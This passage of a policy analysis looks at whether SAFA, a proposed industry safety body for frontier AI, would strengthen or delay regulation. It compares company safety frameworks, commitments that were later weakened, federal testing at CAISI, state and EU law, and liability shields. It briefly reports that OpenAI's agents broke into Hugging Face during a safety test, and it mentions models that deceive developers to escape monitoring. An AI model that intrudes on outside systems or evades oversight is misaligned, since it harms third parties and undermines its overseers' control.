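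Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do. SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

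One result bears directly on SAFA's auditors. All 12 companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without suppression.

The table compares the main companies. Its last column gives the share of each company's changed commitments that became weaker, disappeared or moved to a less prominent document, excluding new commitments. The counts come from a study of later revisions, described below.

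| Company | White House promises with public evidence | Score for safety framework | Changed commitments that became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 94% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 88% |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 58% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | 69% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 46% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | No revision studied |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | No revision studied |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | No revision studied |
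| Apple | 13% | Not scored | No revision studied |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | 65% |

SAFA's three founders have the best record of keeping the White House promises, which counts in the plan's favour. Cohere has the weakest of the 12 frameworks, and its chief executive objects to letting a few large companies write the rules.

### Promises that became weaker

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of successive frameworks from seven companies, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the strength of an obligation or the consequence of a test result. About 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them.

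Readers would have struggled to notice the changes. Where companies published an account of a revision, they did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, counting new commitments. For 30%, they did not even mention the general subject. Zhu found that companies did not clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

These numbers should be read with some caution. Anthropic's Claude did much of the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude checked it. No second person coded the changes independently. Using different coders shifted the main figures by a few percentage points but did not reverse them. A company with a detailed framework also has more commitments to weaken, which may partly explain why OpenAI and Anthropic do badly here despite having the strongest frameworks.

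Some of the changes removed details an auditor would need. Google DeepMind's framework once gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration. A later version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", although the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". A draft framework from xAI contained specific thresholds for hacking ability. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded them in July 2025, and the final framework, published that August, left them out.

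Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. Stelling and colleagues credit it for explaining its reasons at length, but it had kept the commitment only until doing so looked likely to become expensive.

This episode supports both sides of the argument about SAFA. Anthropic's earlier policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, and Google DeepMind and Meta also judge some risks relative to other companies' models. When companies measure themselves against each other, one that lowers its safeguards gives the rest an excuse to follow. A common standard could stop this among SAFA's members, since each would know the others had to meet the same threshold. But if Meta or xAI stayed outside and moved ahead, the members would face the same pressure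 Anthropic did, and no law would prevent them from rewriting the standard together.

### Does a voluntary body delay law or prepare it?

Industries sometimes regulate themselves to avoid government regulation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the chemical association gave this as one of its reasons for creating Responsible Care. The association argued that companies could reduce pollution more cheaply through their own programme than under government rules. That might be true, but legislators can't easily tell an effective programme from one that only looks effective.

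Cigarette advertising is a clear case of self-regulation helping to delay government rules. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) soon proposed compulsory health warnings on packets and in advertisements. That April the tobacco companies announced their own advertising code. It banned advertising aimed at young people, and its administrator, the former New Jersey governor Robert Meyner, could fine a company up to $100,000. The industry cited the code when it asked Congress to restrain the FTC. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on packets but barred the FTC from requiring one in advertisements until mid-1969. By then companies had left the code, and it had lost most of its importance.

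The code gave legislators a respectable reason to wait, although lobbying and the votes of tobacco-growing states also influenced Congress. The code had a well-known leader and the power to fine, both of which SAFA might have, but it still contributed to the delay.

Steam boilers are a case on the other side. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts wrote safety rules for boilers over the next few years, other states began to write theirs, and manufacturers saw that they might have to build a different boiler for each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which later lost the Hydrolevel case, completed a single code in 1914. States and cities then adopted it as law, so they didn't have to work out the engineering themselves.

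The engineers offered legislators a text to enact, while the tobacco companies used theirs to argue against legislation. Boiler makers also wanted uniform laws because otherwise each state would have its own. AI companies have a similar interest if states keep passing their own rules, but a federal law that overrides the states and requires very little could satisfy it just as well.

AI companies' earlier promises have so far had both effects. According to Wang and colleagues, the White House promises of 2023 were supposed to last until regulations covered the same issues. More than three years later, Congress has passed no general law covering them. The Seoul frameworks did prepare the way for law elsewhere. Within two years, the European Union and California had made safety frameworks part of their rules for the largest developers.

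SAFA's founders could make it less likely that SAFA delays legislation by publishing its rules in a form that legislators could copy and setting a date for asking Congress to require them. They could also promise not to use SAFA to argue against a stricter law. Their lobbying would then be a fair test of their intentions, because anyone could check whether they supported the next federal bill on pre-release testing or told Congress that SAFA had made it unnecessary.

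## How would SAFA fit with public testing bodies and laws already in force?

Governments already do part of the work planned for SAFA. Public institutes in the United States and Britain test frontier models, and California and the European Union require large developers to report certain incidents. The law is much less detailed about who is qualified to audit a developer, so SAFA would face the least competition there.

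### The federal testing unit

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It tests models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking, and works with companies on voluntary standards. It can't demand access to a model or stop its release, so it relies on agreements with developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, so all three of SAFA's planned founders already cooperate with a public tester. The May agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's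 *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

CAISI has little money for this work. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, its entire annual budget would buy 16 to 33 audits of the most limited kind.

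In June the House science committee unanimously backed a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it until the bill was closer to a vote in the full House (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

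CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. Officials dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By October CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026, citing The Information).

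Some critics fear that the White House could now alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, ABC News reported, while others hope the move will bring CAISI more influence and money. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped.

In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had still not released the text on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The companies planning SAFA may know what the framework contains because they take part in federal testing, but smaller developers and the public don't.

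### Should SAFA run its own tests?

李 reported that the working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models, and some wanted to add further tests and evaluations to those CAISI already runs.

The doubts about resources are well founded. A private body could pay higher salaries and buy more computing power than CAISI, which matters when finding one rare failure can take thousands of runs. But CAISI can work with federal agencies that hold classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and a private body can't easily buy that access. CAISI could therefore run the tests that need secret information, while SAFA organises the long, expensive ones that don't.

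Some duplication between CAISI and SAFA would be useful. The White House can pressure CAISI and SAFA's founders could pressure SAFA, so a finding that both bodies reached independently would be hard to dismiss as biased. But outsiders could compare their findings only if both bodies published them.

A well-funded SAFA might also give Congress an excuse to keep CAISI small. OpenAI, at least, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests it doesn't see private testing as a complete substitute.

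Britain's AI Security Institute is the stronger public tester, with a budget of roughly $80 million if the Associated Press comparison is right. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the institute offered to help developers establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, and said it was not trying to make requirements compulsory. It also warned that risks now emerge earlier, during a model's development. A SAFA rule that applied only shortly before release would miss those risks.

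### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was amended to be much closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers on 2 August 2026.

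A code of practice explains how developers can meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California | Models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
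| Testing | Publish a safety framework; summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | Publish a safety framework | Evaluate the model, including by trying to break its safeguards |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | Without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
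| Outside audits | Not required; developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | Not required | The code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A lab with $30 billion in revenue could be fined up to $900 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a single violation in California.

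Following SAFA's rules would not excuse a company from any of these duties. California can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, but SAFA's rules would not be federal. SAFA could still save its members work by designing one form that covers everything the three governments ask for. Members would have to complete it in time for the shortest deadline, which is 24 hours under California's law when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

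The laws cover models based largely on how much computing power went into training them, while SAFA would reportedly use benchmark scores. A small company might build a very capable model with little computing power by training it on a stronger model's answers. SAFA's rules could cover that model even if neither state's law did.

### Incidents and audits that the laws miss

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

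OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, and no source reports that anyone was hurt. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the break-in under SB 53. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that the exemption covers an accident during such a test. SAFA could require reports of these incidents without new legislation, but only from companies that had agreed to its rules.

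The strongest American commitment on audits is the voluntary White House accord. In early December, its six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

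SAFA's founders are among the signatories, and they may have to choose auditors before SAFA has defined what makes an auditor qualified. If SAFA later set a standard that those auditors couldn't meet, the founders would have to replace them or ask for an exception, so they would have good reason to prefer a standard that their auditors already met.

SAFA's qualifications could have a more immediate use in Europe. The EU code allows a developer to go without outside evaluators if it has searched early and failed to find qualified ones. A public list of qualified firms would make it harder for a developer to claim that it couldn't find any, if European officials trusted the list.

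### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal statute that replaces them. President Trump can't do so alone, although in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, have drafted a broader federal framework that would include safety provisions for frontier models and pre-empt many state AI laws, Roll Call reported. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. After the Hugging Face break-in, he also wanted the bill to include rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). No federal law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act is known to have passed by early December.

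Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. In 2026 the EU moved to postpone parts of the AI Act that deal with high-risk uses, but not the duties on general-purpose models, so those duties look stable for now.

### How a private standard gains legal force

A legislature or regulator can write a private standard into law, as states did with the engineers' boiler code. Federal law requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical, so that they don't have to write their own. A standard qualifies only if it comes from an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. SAFA would struggle to meet that test if its three founders wrote the rules alone.

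Frequent updates would also make SAFA's tests hard to write into law. Federal agencies normally adopt a particular edition of a standard. If SAFA revised its tests every three months, as Hassabis suggested for his proposed body, a regulation would be four revisions out of date after a year. A law could instead require developers to pass whatever tests SAFA was currently using, but SAFA, a private body, could then change their legal duties on its own. Critics have raised a similar constitutional objection to FINRA, even though the SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules.

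In the EU, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. Recognised European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request, so SAFA could contribute ideas but could not issue one itself.

Courts can also give a private standard legal weight without a new statute. Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and an industry standard is evidence of what careful companies do. SAFA's rules could therefore affect a company that never joined. If Meta skipped a test that SAFA required of its members, and the test would have caught a fault that injured someone, the victim's lawyers would cite the omission as evidence that Meta was careless.

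Following the standard would help a developer defend itself in court but might not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise hold a SAFA member liable even if it had followed the standard, if the court found the standard too weak.

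The class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may be an early test of how courts treat harm done by AI agents. The plaintiffs allege that the break-in violated California's computer fraud law, and they cite SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence, Duball reported.

A statute can go further and give companies a legal defence for complying with a standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that suffer a data breach a defence against some lawsuits if their security programme followed a recognised framework. The recognised frameworks include the payment card industry's own standard, but a business relying on it must also follow another one. Ohio thus gives a private standard legal value without letting the industry that wrote it decide alone what security is good enough.

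### The verification bills

Several states have considered a similar shield for AI, built around independent verification organisations. These would be private bodies that a state licenses to check AI systems. The non-profit Fathom has promoted the idea.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and withdraw those licences. Developers could choose whether to have a model certified. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the certification would give its developer a defence in court.

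Suppose a certified model helps an attacker shut down a hospital's computers and a patient is harmed. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer could present its certificate as evidence of care, but a jury could find it unconvincing. Under SB 813 as introduced, proof of certification could defeat the claim unless an exception applied. A milder version would presume the developer had been careful but let the patient prove otherwise, for example by showing it had hidden a bad test result from the verifier.

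A shield like this would solve SAFA's problem of persuading companies to join, because only members would get its protection. It would also make a lenient verifier much more dangerous. A worthless certificate does limited harm when victims can still sue, but under a strong shield they might receive nothing. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that a state planning to protect developers from lawsuits should not let them choose and pay their own verifiers.

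SAFA could apply for a licence as a verification organisation or write the standards that licensed organisations use. The second role seems more realistic, since a body founded by three developers would struggle to show it was independent of them. Neither role is available yet. SB 813 stalled in the California Senate in 2025, and no state is known to have licensed a verification organisation by early December 2026.

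### Formal standards and the Paris Call

In June 2026, INCITS, a US standards developer accredited by ANSI, began drafting a standard that may have a better claim to legal adoption than anything SAFA writes alone. ANSI invited industry, government, universities and civil society to take part in the consensus-based process. The standard would cover the whole process of managing severe risks from frontier AI, including cyber and biological threats, which is broader than pre-release testing. However, a risk management framework does not necessarily specify which test to run or what score is too dangerous.

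INCITS could set lasting requirements, such as testing every frontier model for hacking ability, and SAFA could maintain the tests and update them as models improved. A regulator could then adopt the INCITS text without amending the law every few months. For this to work, the two groups would have to agree on definitions early, but no source reports any contact between SAFA's planners and the INCITS project.

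The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration signed on 9 November 2026, overlaps with SAFA's plans for testing and incident reports. Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

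OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Google does not necessarily object to outside testing, since it reportedly plans to support such tests through SAFA. But because Google did not sign, SAFA could not adopt the Paris text as something all three founders had already accepted. SAFA could instead supply details that the declaration lacks, such as what counts as a serious incident and how quickly a company must send an alert.
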